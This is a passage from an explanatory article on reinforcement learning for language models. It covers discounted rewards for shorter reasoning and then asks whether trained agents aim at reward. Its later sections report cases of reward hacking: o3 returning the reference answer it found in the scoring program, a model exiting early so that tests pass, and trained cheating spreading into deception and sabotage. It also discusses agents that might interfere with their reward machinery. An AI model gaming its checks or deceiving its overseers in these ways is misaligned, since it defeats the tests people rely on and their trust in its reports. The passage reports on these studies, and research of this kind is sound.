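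P × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible chance of success and, among all policies with that chance, the shortest successful answers. The proof covers a finite set of policies. A neural network's parameters vary continuously, so there can be policies that give shorter answers and are only slightly less accurate, and there may then be no γ below 1 high enough to make the most accurate policy optimal. Ayoub and colleagues return to a finite set by considering a model that always chooses its most probable token, as it may when deployed.

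Their method multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning. They don't discount the reward for correct formatting or the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, dropped by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They trained with GRPO, which shows how little the choice of objective depends on having a critic. Some of their results are:

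| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
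| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad problems | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

The answers became 13 to 37 per cent shorter in these tests, and accuracy hardly changed in most of them. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to fewer than two extra problems solved per attempt. Accuracy was stable partly because of how they chose γ: they took the settings that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training and picked the one with the shortest answers. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy, as we would expect from the example above.

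All these answers are short, at most 4,096 tokens in the main tests. Models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens would need a γ much closer to 1.

### Does a trained agent aim at reward?

Three claims about a trained agent are separate: that it scores well on its reward, that its policy is optimal, and that it aims at reward. People can easily confuse them when they go from "we trained it to maximise reward" to "it wants reward".

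Anyone with the reward function can check how much reward a policy gets by running the agent, but checking whether the policy is optimal is usually infeasible. A policy is optimal only if no action has a positive advantage in any state, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The check is easy if the reward is 0 or 1 and the model always gets 1, because no policy can do better from those prompts. Qi and colleagues' small model came close to this on its 1,460 training problems. With some settings, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose early in training and then fell while its training reward stayed high. Such a policy is close to optimal as measured by J, which depends only on the prompts it trained on, even though it is getting worse on others and so doesn't meet the state-by-state definition.

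The third claim is about what goes on inside the agent, so knowing that a policy is optimal doesn't settle it. In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning agents will not, by default, come to value reward itself. In a policy-gradient method, reward scales an update to the parameters. It strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and that computation need not involve thinking about reward.

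The two-loop agent is a very clear example of a system with an almost optimal policy and no aims. After enough training, its single parameter might be 5, and it then goes right 99.3 per cent of the time. If we now stop training and remove the reward of 2 from the right loop, the agent will keep going right, because nothing in it refers to that reward.

Turner's critics reply that this may not hold for more capable agents. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued in the same year that human feedback contains mistakes, and that a model that predicts how its trainers will score it can collect extra reward wherever they are wrong. Training would then favour that model over an honest one. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne considered agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Such an agent has to form a hypothesis about where its rewards come from. One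 natural hypothesis is that they come from the machinery that delivers them, and an agent that accepts it may judge that interfering with the machinery is a good plan.

These arguments are compatible with Turner's point about how the update works. The disagreement with him is about which computations long and varied training is likely to strengthen, and that can't be worked out from the algebra of the gradient.

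Experiments show that agents can learn to pursue a goal other than the one they were rewarded for. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the reward is for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization. Rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the far end had agreed in every training level, so a high score was consistent with either goal, the same kind of ambiguity found in inverse reinforcement learning.

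Other evidence seems to favour Turner's critics. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks, though in less than 1 per cent on a larger set of software tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead found the reference answer in the scoring program and returned it. In another 2025 study, OpenAI researchers found that a model in training made its programs exit early so that the tests would count as passed.

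Researchers call this reward hacking, although by the definition there is nothing wrong with it. If the reward is for passing the tests, a policy that reliably rigs them has a higher expected return than one that tries honestly and sometimes fails, so the fault is in the reward. Reward hacking doesn't prove that the model aims at reward, because rigging the tests also makes them pass and finishes the task sooner, and a model that had learned to pursue either of those results would also rig them.

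A study by Anthropic researchers in November 2025 comes closer to separating these possibilities. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and the models learned to cheat. With ordinary instructions, the models also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage work in unrelated situations. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable in these tasks, the models cheated just as much, but the bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Training therefore produced models with quite different dispositions even though it rewarded the same cheating in both cases.
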